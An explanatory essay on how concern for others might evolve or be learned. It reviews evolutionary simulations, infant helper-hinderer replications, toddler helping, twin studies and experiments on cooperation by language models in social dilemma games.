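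These results show that learners quickly adopt cooperation when their rewards favour it, but not that selection would produce such rewards, because Rosseau and colleagues assigned the rewards and simulated no selection. Their measure of similarity, h, also differs from r, the relatedness in Hamilton's rule. With two versions of each gene, strangers match on half their genes on average, so their average h is 1/2. If c/b is 1/3, a learner will help the average stranger. But strangers have an r of about 0 however many genes they share, because helping a random member of the population does not make the helper's genes more common relative to others.

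### Helping strangers

Relatedness explains concern for a child better than concern for a stranger. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) offer an explanation for generosity to people one will probably never meet again. Nobody can be certain that a meeting is the last. Someone who wrongly expects to meet a person again risks one loss, but wrongly assuming the meeting is the last can mean missing years of cooperation.

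In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and relationships that last ten rounds on average, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player rather than defecting lowers a player's payoff by 1 if they meet only once and raises it by 8 if they start a relationship. A player should therefore cooperate unless she is more than 8/9 certain that they will not meet again. For this reason, selection in Delton and colleagues' simulations produced agents that cooperated even when there were signs that they would meet only once.

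Such a person looks kind, and she may be. Selection could have made her calculate the odds, or given her a liking for people that leads to much the same behaviour. That liking would be a real prosocial preference, even though it spread because it was advantageous. We cannot tell from the simulations which evolved, because they reproduce behaviour but not motives.

Models in which the rewards themselves evolve suggest that selection favours a more cautious motive than general concern for others. In one such model, the rewards most likely to last made mutual cooperation pleasant and cooperating alone unpleasant. Purely other-regarding rewards evolved only under special conditions, and selfish rewards could also succeed.

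Suppose a player gets an extra 2 from mutual cooperation and loses an extra 1 if she cooperates alone. In a single donation game, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 to her, more than the 2 she would get by exploiting a cooperator. Cooperating alone is worth −2 and mutual defection is worth 0. The game has become a stag hunt for her, and she cooperates if she thinks her partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. She would treat Carla well even if she had no revenge to fear. But she would need another motive to care for an infant, who cannot cooperate with her.

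### What the researchers supplied

All these simulations started with conditions that favoured some outcomes. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, selection acted on only two rules. The researchers also tuned the tolerance for inequality in each game, mostly to the value that earned a team learner the most against selfish partners, though they report similar results with one value for all the main games. Their work shows that team learning can spread once it exists, but not how likely a mutation is to produce it. Wang and colleagues allowed a wider range of preferences to evolve, but their reward networks received only the players' earnings as input, so any preference that evolved had to be about who earned what. In natural evolution, no such input was supplied. Genes that made people respond to others' welfare would have had to evolve, which is hard if genes cannot specify learned concepts directly.

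Selection might have had a different result if more options had been available. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) measures how much theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, helps cooperation to evolve. This ability could make cooperation easier to learn without making anyone care more about other people.

Repeated partners are the easiest of the supplied conditions to find in human ancestry. Our ancestors lived by foraging for most of our species' history, and the foragers known to anthropologists mostly live in small camps where people deal with one another for years. Some researchers argue that our ancestors met strangers so seldom that a general willingness to cooperate did them little harm, and that people still have it today in cities full of strangers. Delton and colleagues' explanation allows for more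 frequent encounters with strangers, as long as people were uncertain enough about which of them they would meet again.

Selection among groups is harder to find. Wang and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same reward network, which prevented selfish members from benefiting at the others' expense. Human groups have never been so uniform. Foragers often move between camps and marry into other groups, so neighbouring groups are genetically similar, which leaves less variation for selection among groups to act on. In the simulated populations of Goldsby and colleagues, moving just 5 percent of offspring to other groups noticeably weakened the effect of selection among groups. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) finds that migration between generations determines whether selfish or other-regarding preferences evolve.

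Culture could make groups more uniform than their genes do, because a newcomer who marries into a group can adopt its norms but not its genes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared reward network might represent a norm that all members of a group learn, and that spreads if groups with that norm do well. If the change came mostly from norms rather than genes, cooperation would still have become easier to learn over the generations, because children grew up among people who already taught and rewarded it. But an infant taken from that group at birth would have no special readiness to cooperate.

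Explaining how care for relatives evolved takes the fewest special assumptions. Human infants depend on adults for years, as the young did in the simulations where parental feeding evolved, and mothers easily recognise their newborns. Selection would therefore have strongly favoured people who found the welfare of at least some others rewarding in itself. Once this motive existed, a small change in how people recognised their kin could have extended it to friends and neighbours.

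## How much concern for others infants and children bring with them

If selection gave people some concern for others, or made them quick to learn it, signs of that concern should appear early in life, in different cultures, and before adults have taught children much. Psychologists have looked for these signs in infants too young to speak, in toddlers who see an adult in difficulty, and in twins.

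### Helpers and hinderers

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants a character repeatedly failing to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. Once the infants began to lose interest, an experimenter put the helper and the hinderer within reach. All twelve 6-month-olds and 14 of the sixteen 10-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, infants chose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer. According to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*, the researchers concluded that the capacity to judge others by their social behaviour is "universal and unlearned".

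Such a capacity would not amount to kindness, because an infant who reaches for the helper may only want company that could be useful to her. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom note that all social animals benefit from knowing who may help or harm them. A selfish player in the donation game would also benefit from picking a partner with a record of helping. *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2014) nevertheless treats the infant studies as support for an innate moral core that would stay essentially intact throughout life and limit how later experience shapes a person's morality.

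*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* suggested a simpler reason for the infants' choices. Conspicuous events in the videos, such as the climber bouncing, could have made one character more attractive whether or not it helped. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the climber's gaze mattered. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill, as if it wanted to get there.

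Attempts to repeat the findings gave mixed results. In a related study, 75 percent of 9-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat this result and found no preference either time. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study with videos that Woo and Hamlin had made. They sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions, followed her advice, and began the main experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Sixteen of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. In Woo and Hamlin's own laboratory, 23 of 32 infants had chosen the helper after watching the same videos.

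With samples this small, luck could explain much of the difference. But Schlingloff and colleagues cite a statistical summary of 26 studies. It found a preference for helpers overall, with larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in studies by independent laboratories.

### A thousand infants

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant studies, repeated the hill study as its fourth project, with Hamlin taking part. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, of whom 567 were included in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34 percent chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85 percent chose the one that pushed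 it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 percent or from the other. If infants liked helping, the figure should have been higher in the social condition.

If about half of the 567 infants were in each condition, the margin of error for the social condition is about 6 percentage points. The true rate could then be 55 percent, but it is very unlikely to be as high as the 72 percent in Woo and Hamlin's sample or the 93 percent in the original study. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in this scenario is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

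*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* originally reported that infants who lost interest in the videos before the test, and so had probably taken in more of them, were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher. This might have suggested that the other infants needed more time. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) explains that the effect came from the control condition, where no one was helped. There was no reliable effect across the two conditions, and the study's conclusions did not change.

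Michael Frank, who co-authored the study, discusses two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The earlier positive results may have been false, or this set of videos may have been a poor one, perhaps because the action was too fast. The project tested many infants but used only one way of showing them help. Frank admits that the second explanation is uncomfortable too, since it would mean that many experts together designed a procedure that failed to produce a real effect.

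A newer study gives some support to his caution. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used video calls to show 24 infants a toy bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit rolled the ball back, and another ran off with it. When both rabbits appeared together afterwards, 22 of the infants looked longer at the one that had returned the ball. On average, infants looked at that rabbit for about 10 seconds and at the other for about 6.6 seconds. But in a second experiment, when one rabbit acted out of character once after four consistent acts, the evidence for a preference was mixed. When the odd act came first, there was no evidence of a preference.

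These infants were slightly older than those in ManyBabies 4, they saw a different scene, and they only had to look. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the sample was small and one of the researchers was Hamlin, whose laboratory has tended to find larger effects.

The null result with the hill videos removes most of the 2007 study's support for an unlearned preference for helpers at six months. It does not show that infants lack all concern for others, because nobody in the experiment asked them to help or measured how they felt about the climber's failure. Concern could also develop in the second year without being learned, as walking does.

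### Toddlers who help without a reward

Toddlers' behavior is better evidence of concern than infants' choices between puppets. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees*, gave 24 children aged 18 months ten chances to help an unfamiliar adult. In one task he dropped a marker and reached for it without success. In another he bumped into a closed cabinet with his hands full. Each task had a control version in which he did not need help, for example because he had thrown the marker down on purpose.

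Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and in six of the ten tasks they did so reliably more often than in the control version. In 84 percent of cases they acted within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said what was wrong. He gave them no reward or praise.

Three young human-raised chimpanzees also handed over objects that were out of an adult's reach, but they did not help reliably in the other kinds of task. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) then tested semi-free-ranging chimpanzees in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*. These chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person as much as human infants did, with or without a reward, and still helped when it took more effort. In a third experiment, chimpanzees used a skill they had just learned to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

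According to Science News' *Ape Aid* (2007), the researchers suggest that altruism goes back to the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, roughly six million years ago. If so, children need no moral teaching to begin helping. But chimpanzees in human care have often received food from people, and may have learned that pleasing a person brings rewards. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, because the chimpanzee that needed help had nothing obvious to offer. An earlier study found that chimpanzees tended not to share food even when sharing would have left them no worse off. According to The Psychologist, Tomasello and colleagues answer that food brings out competition between chimpanzees and so makes a poor test of altruism.

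A child of eighteen months is young to have absorbed moral rules, but she has already had a lot of time to learn. She has been awake for about 6,000 hours, many of them with adults who tend to give her food, games and attention when they are in a good mood. Several later experiments therefore tested whether teaching or reward explains why toddlers help.

In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017), Dahl and colleagues encouraged and praised half of a group of infants aged 13 to 18 months when they helped. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference among the older infants. A few minutes of encouragement from adults can thus teach helping at the age when it first appears. Parents who encourage helping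 every day could have a large effect by 18 months.

Other results count against the idea that toddlers help in order to get something. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello gave some children a toy each time they helped. Once the toys stopped, these children helped less than children who had never received any. If toddlers helped only for rewards, the children who never received toys should have helped little. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach and colleagues (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a child is aroused. The children became calmer when an adult in difficulty got help, and it made little difference whether they or somebody else provided it. If they had wanted credit, they should have become calmer when they gave the help than when somebody else did.

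This is the closest any of these experiments comes to detecting a prosocial preference. But the children may have been pleased just to see a task finished. Even if they wanted the adult to be helped, they could have developed that preference through experience in their first two years.

Comparing cultures is another way to check whether children learn to help from teaching, because teaching practices differ between cultures. Callaghan and colleagues (2011), in *Early Social Cognition in Three Cultural Contexts*, tested young children in rural Canada, Peru and India on several social skills, including helping, and found mostly similar performance. This makes it unlikely that helping depends on the habits of Western middle-class parents. The result fits an inborn motive, but children could also have learned to help in all three places, because infants in each depend on adults who feed and comfort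 them.

### Learning to enjoy someone else's happiness

In shard theory's example of the girl at the bus stop, past rewards could have taught her to value her friend's smile, his company or his happiness. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), by Yi Zhang and colleagues, tests whether people can learn to value another person's happiness itself. In four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States, another person's state of mind predicted whether the participant would win or lose money. Happiness predicted gains for some participants, while unhappiness predicted gains for others.

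Afterwards, participants for whom the two had occurred together reported more empathy for that person in new situations. The values they had learned also affected whether they chose to benefit others. A news report, *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training*, adds that the other person was a character with no voice or facial features, so participants could not have been copying an expression. They also pressed keys for longer to see the character happy again.

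This favours the idea that concern can be learned, because the learning went beyond a habit of liking smiles. A girl who values her friend's happiness, and not just his smile, can be glad of good news in his letter and of anything else that makes him happy, including things she has never come across. General learning processes seem able to take someone from valuing the smile to valuing the happiness, even when the starting motive is as selfish as wanting money.

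The experiments do not show how much empathy the pairing created. The two groups could also have differed because participants who profited from someone's unhappiness lost some of the sympathy they would normally have felt. The participants were also all adults with years of experience of sharing other people's good fortune, so they may have been reviving an old association, which takes less learning than forming a new one.

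USC Dornsife, the college where the researchers work, reports that the effect lasted even without rewards. An online experiment can show this only over a short time, but friendships last for years. If the friend's happiness stops bringing the girl anything good, she should gradually stop valuing it, because the correction in Byrnes's argument against empathy by default also applies to learned associations.

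Close friends and families may well keep providing the reward, since people in a good mood are more generous and better company. Wachtel writes in the university's announcement of the study that such bonds may be harder to form in competitive settings, where one person's gain is another's loss. Learning therefore explains affection among people who depend on each other better than it explains lasting concern for people who offer nothing in return. That kind of concern requires either an inborn drive that keeps supplying the reward or something that slows the unlearning.

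### What twins add

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, a greater resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. A rough estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If ratings of helpfulness correlate at 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, for example, the estimate is 0.6.

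Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial Behavior From Early to Middle Childhood*, studied thousands of pairs of British twins whose parents had rated how readily the twins shared, helped and comforted others. At age 2, genetic differences accounted for about a third of the variation, and the twins' shared surroundings accounted for almost half. By age 7, genetic differences accounted for about three-fifths and shared surroundings for almost none. Miller argued against shard theory by pointing to heritability that rises with age, but inborn drives that gradually steer people's lives would also produce such a rise.

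The figures for age 2 are more relevant here because they suggest that family influence on children's helpfulness is strongest around the age when helping begins, which is consistent with the effect of encouragement on the youngest infants. That influence may be overestimated, however, because the same parent rates both twins and may tend to see all children as helpful or as unhelpful.

Twin studies of children who show little concern for anyone bear more directly on whether there is an inborn social drive. Psychologists say that children who feel little guilt and seem unmoved by others' distress have callous-unemotional traits. *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds* (Viding and colleagues, 2005) used teachers' ratings of twins to study these traits. Genes explained about two-thirds of the difference between the children with the highest scores and the rest,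 and shared surroundings explained none of it. Antisocial behaviour was about 80 percent heritable in children with these traits and about 30 percent in children without them.

One twin can thus learn to care about others while the other, raised in the same home, does not, if they differ in the relevant genes. This is a problem for any theory in which ordinary experience of people is enough for a child to learn concern for others. We can't tell from this what the genes do. They could weaken a social drive, as Byrnes's account would suggest, or make a child less sensitive to punishment of every kind, as Millidge's would.

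Parents can still make a difference to children who inherit a risk of callous behaviour. *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hyde et al., 2016) studied families that had adopted a child soon after birth. Antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted callous behaviour in toddlers who had had little or no contact with her. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother often praised the child and responded warmly.

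### A motive, or a readiness to learn one

If a child had an inborn motive to care about others, another person's happiness would be rewarding to her before it had ever brought her anything. An inborn readiness would only make her quick to learn to value that happiness, or slow to stop valuing it. Rats have this kind of readiness with food. They learn to avoid a new taste after getting sick once, but they seldom connect sickness with a light or a sound.

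Twin studies cannot distinguish inborn concern for others from inherited differences in how fast children learn it, because both make identical twins alike. Suppose two children at first place no value on other people's happiness, and each time someone's happiness brings them a reward, that value moves towards 1 by a fixed share of the remaining distance. If genes alone make that share 3 percent for one child and 1 percent for the other, the values after 50 occasions are 0.78 and 0.39. The first child now seems twice as caring, although neither was born with any concern. After 200 occasions the values are almost 1 and 0.87, so a difference in speed alone should shrink with age. Large differences in concern among adults would need a further cause, such as a drive that differs in strength.

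The age at which concern appears also doesn't show whether it is inborn or learned. In Byrnes's model, an inborn drive responds to a friend's pain only after the child has learned to recognise pain from her own injuries, so the drive could be present for months before it showed. A six-month-old who shows no concern may therefore have the drive but lack the concepts it depends on. Helping at 18 months may also be entirely learned.

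Researchers could adapt the conditioning experiments to test whether people learn to like others' happiness more readily than other signals. They could pay one group when another person is happy, a second when that person is unhappy, and a third when a lamp turns blue. They could measure how quickly each group comes to like its signal, then stop paying and measure how long the liking lasts. If it forms and fades equally fast in all three groups, general learning is enough to explain the effect. If people learn to like happiness sooner and keep liking it longer, they have a bias towards kindness. Adults could have learned that bias in childhood, so the test would be most informative with very young children.

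An inborn motive is harder to isolate, since a toddler who helps a stranger may be applying what she learned from her parents. Researchers can't tell the two apart from her first few minutes with him. But if she met him every week and his happiness never brought her even a smile, her concern should gradually fade if it was only learned and persist if an inborn drive keeps rewarding it.

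## Whether language models keep the cooperation they learn from human text

A toddler who helps a stranger has human genes and has lived among people, so it is hard to tell which made her helpful. Language models come closer to separating these influences, because they have no innate drives but learn from text written by people who have them. If human data is enough to teach cooperation, language models should cooperate, and keep cooperating as their developers train them to solve harder problems.

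Many language models cooperate, some more than people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When players knew that their partners would change, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time on average, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. Yet some much more capable models hardly cooperate. They may have lost the cooperation they had learned, or they may have understood the game differently.

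### What a model can take from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. Suppose a woman in a story finds a wallet on a train. To predict the next sentence well, the model needs to represent what an honest person would do, what a thief would do, and which clues in the story distinguish the two. If most people in its training text behave decently in such situations, decent plans will come up first when the model writes its own continuation. Even though it has never enjoyed a smile, the model would then have something like Pope's value-laden prior.

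A language model also learns how thieves behave, and it learns from game theory textbooks that a rational player defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. Its behaviour can therefore depend heavily on which kind of text a prompt resembles. Suppose a model treats a game either as an everyday story about sharing, in which people cooperate 90 percent of the time, or as a textbook exercise, in which they cooperate 5 percent of the time. If the prompt's wording makes the story 95 percent likely, the model cooperates in about 86 percent of games. If talk of players and payoffs lowers that likelihood to 20 percent, the same model cooperates in 22 percent of games.

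After a model has learned from human text, developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. This can strengthen cooperation, since people tend to prefer helpful answers. Two models that habitually defect may never discover the benefit of cooperating with each other. Habits from human text can solve this problem by leading both models to cooperate from the start, so that they find the benefit in their first game.

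Reinforcement learning can also gradually remove the tendency to cooperate, even from a model that starts out highly cooperative, if the reward keeps favoring defection. Suppose a developer rewards a model for its own payoff in a single donation game, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, and each round of training multiplies the odds that it cooperates by 0.8. A model that cooperates 95 percent of the time starts with odds of 19 to 1. It cooperates less than half the time after 14 rounds of training, and only about 2 percent of the time after 30.

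### Models that reason before they answer

Much of the evidence concerns reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a 15-round public goods game with seven agents. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the seven agents. Each token contributed therefore returned about 0.23 of a token to its contributor and gave the other six agents about 1.37 tokens in total.

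Before contributing, agents chose between two groups. In one, they could do nothing about free-riders. In the other, each received 20 more tokens and could spend them to reward or punish fellow members. If nobody spent any, each member of this second group would earn 52 tokens when all contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal, so any selfishness did not come from the instructions.

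| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
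| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models from OpenAI. Groups of o1-mini agents gave less and less until contributions reached zero, while the four ordinary models kept their contributions up. The ordinary models supported cooperation mostly by rewarding, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked the agents to justify their decisions and had GPT-4o sort the answers. Appeals to the common good were 63 percentage points more common among models that sustained cooperation than among those whose contributions collapsed. Answers from the models whose contributions collapsed referred more often to the Nash equilibrium, which in this game is for nobody to contribute. When the researchers changed the game's numbers or presented it as a story, Llama still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

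More reasoning did not always reduce contributions, however. o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in its reasoning setting. The figures for its highest setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They put GPT-4o in a group of four in which each player could keep 100 points or give them to a fund that doubled them and shared them out. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when the prompt made it write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by about 58 percent. In one example with five reasoning steps, its last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest.

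They also compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from five companies. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them up so that the partner received 200, which makes it a donation game with b twice c. The table shows how many times out of 100 trials each model cooperated.

| Ordinary version, then reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
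| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| Qwen3-30B, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 0 | 64, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, since OpenAI trained them differently. Qwen and Claude allow a better test because the researchers could switch each model's extended thinking on or off. Turning it on took Qwen from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. So thinking longer does not always make a model defect. Its choice seems to depend on which considerations its training leads it to include in its reasoning and how much weight they get.

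Li and Shirado suggest that training reasoning models may favour competitive thinking, because many of the tasks developers test them on resemble exams or board games, where success means outscoring others. If so, the models have carried a habit from one kind of task to another. The suggestion fits Qwen better than Claude, but we cannot test it without knowing how the two companies trained their models.

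Free-riding also worked badly for groups of reasoning models. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, but the partners then cooperated less, the same problem McAvoy and colleagues' selfish learners had.

### The same game in other words

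DeepSeek-V3 cooperated steadily in one of these studies and mostly defected in the other. The games differed in that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues allowed partial contributions, repeated the game and let agents reward each other. Even so, the contrast is a reason to be cautious about calling a model cooperative or selfish based on one experiment.

Changes that leave a game's rules intact can also affect how much models cooperate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through five kinds of game and changed one feature at a time. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But changes that only presented the same information differently affected behaviour in just 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to what the agents were told, such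 as describing the actions in moral terms or giving an agent a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111.

The amount of history in the prompt can also greatly affect cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports cooperation rates in four social dilemmas for models that answered without reasoning. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated about 1 percent of the time with no history, 91 percent with a history of length two and under 2 percent with one of length 80. In another, it cooperated 100 percent of the time at every length above zero. A stable concern for the other players would not appear and disappear as the length of the history changed.

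Telling a model to be selfish has the most obvious effect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of six models to maximise its own total points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In four social dilemmas in which the players met only once, all the recent models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

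Tewolde and colleagues note that this differs from the earlier findings, in which ordinary models were the cooperative ones. They speculate that companies now train even their ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. A simpler explanation is that the models were following the instruction to score as many points as possible. A kind person given that instruction in a game will usually follow it too, and we would not conclude that she is selfish. GPT-4o may have cooperated more because it was worse at following the instruction. Tewolde and colleagues saw it recognise that one action was always better and still pick at random to "stay unpredictable".

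### What selfish instructions can achieve

The instruction makes *CoopEval* weak evidence about the models' values but a good test of whether self-interest can support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues added different arrangements to the same dilemmas and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. In the table, 0 percent is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

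| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of their past games and their partners' games | 23% | Not tested |
| New partners, with records of their own past games only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator who can play for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

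A contract can change the payoffs so that cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 1.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating still earns 2, but defecting earns only 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out.

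A mediator can do much the same without payments. It can cooperate for both players if both let it decide, and if only one does, defect for that player. A player then never does worse by letting the mediator decide than by deciding for herself. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators and vote on them. Usually at least one proposal won every player's approval, and one good proposal was often enough.

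For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users switched to whichever models earned the most. In single games, this switching drove out the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's payoffs. With a mediator, contracts or repeated games, it raised cooperation to almost 100 percent. This supports the view that self-interest can be enough for cooperation when suitable institutions exist. The models also mostly justified cooperating by their own payoffs, which supports the same view.

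Records of past conduct helped much less, although in theory they can also sustain cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Merrill and McAvoy's learners did well with changing partners, but they adjusted their policies over many thousands of games, while the language models had to interpret a record the first time they saw it. Better communication may help. *CoopEval* did not test this, but in *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, which compares two small models, exact numerical promises improved cooperation much more than vague slogans did.

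### Calculating or remembering

Reasoning models may defect because they recognise the prisoner's dilemma and give the textbook answer, as their frequent references to the Nash equilibrium suggest. Tewolde and colleagues also found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because it is either simpler than the other games or more common in the training text.

One way to check is to change a game's payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong, as Bin Tareaf did with the ultimatum game. There were 100 points to divide, and in the changed version a player who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. Players then earned the most by refusing offers below 40 and accepting offers above it. Of the twelve models, only the one reasoning model switched from refusing to accepting at the right threshold. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, and two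 moved it in the wrong direction. At least in this game, the reasoning model responded to the payoffs and the others mostly did not.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used the harmony game, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma but makes cooperation the better choice for each player whatever the other does. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated in only about 60 percent of cases. They often tried to match the other player's behaviour and did not notice that defecting could only lower their own payoff. Three newer reasoning models cooperated every time.

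Lack of competence can make a model look selfish, as it did in the harmony game, but it can also make a model look generous, which changes how we should read the earlier comparisons. GPT-4o gave freely in Li and Shirado's experiments, and some of that giving may have come from a general habit of choosing the friendlier option without calculating what it would give up. A model that learns to make this calculation can become less cooperative without losing a prosocial preference, because it may never have had one. Cooperation is better evidence of a prosocial preference when the model has calculated what it will give up.

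### When there are no more rounds

The three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, also played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Each partner was either generous or extortionate, had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and showed a face whose expression changed after each round. The models relied mainly on how the partner played. They cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and in 18 percent with extortionate ones. They cooperated in 62 percent of rounds when the partner had a good reputation and in 42 percent when it had a bad one. Facial expressions made little difference overall.

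The models cooperated with extorters at a low rate, although cooperation is the most profitable reply to a strategy like those Press and Dyson described. If the scripted partners used such a strategy, the models gave up points by refusing to cooperate, as did the students who played against an extortionate program. In one game, Claude explained that it would answer defection with defection so that its partner would not expect to get away with exploiting it. Claude could have learned this response from people's writing about fairness or from a textbook chapter on tit-for-tat.

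The last round is close to the donation game's test for kindness, in which there is no prospect of further rounds. Against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more often when the partner's expressions had been friendly. In this game a player earned 5 points for mutual cooperation and 7 for defecting against a cooperator, so Claude passed up 2 points that it could have taken without retaliation.

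Calling this kindness would go too far, because the points are worth nothing to a language model outside the game, so giving them up is not like giving up money. Claude could also be imitating people, who often cooperate when theory predicts that they will defect. But its behaviour counts against the idea that more capable models inevitably stop cooperating once they understand the game. GPT-5.2 also understood the game, judging by its results in the harmony game, but behaved differently. De Melo and colleagues ran only ten games per condition, the models' partners did not adapt, and all three companies have since released more capable models.

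### When helping costs nothing

In most of these games, a player must give something up to help the other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this sacrifice. If c is 0 in the donation game, any concern for the other player makes helping worthwhile, and a completely selfish player has no reason to refuse.

Ten agents, all running the same model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send information without charge, and senders kept their own copies. A public list showed who held what. The researchers told the agents to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always requesting what it needed, sending what others requested and submitting finished tasks.

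Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. General capability did not predict performance across the eight models, but eight are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

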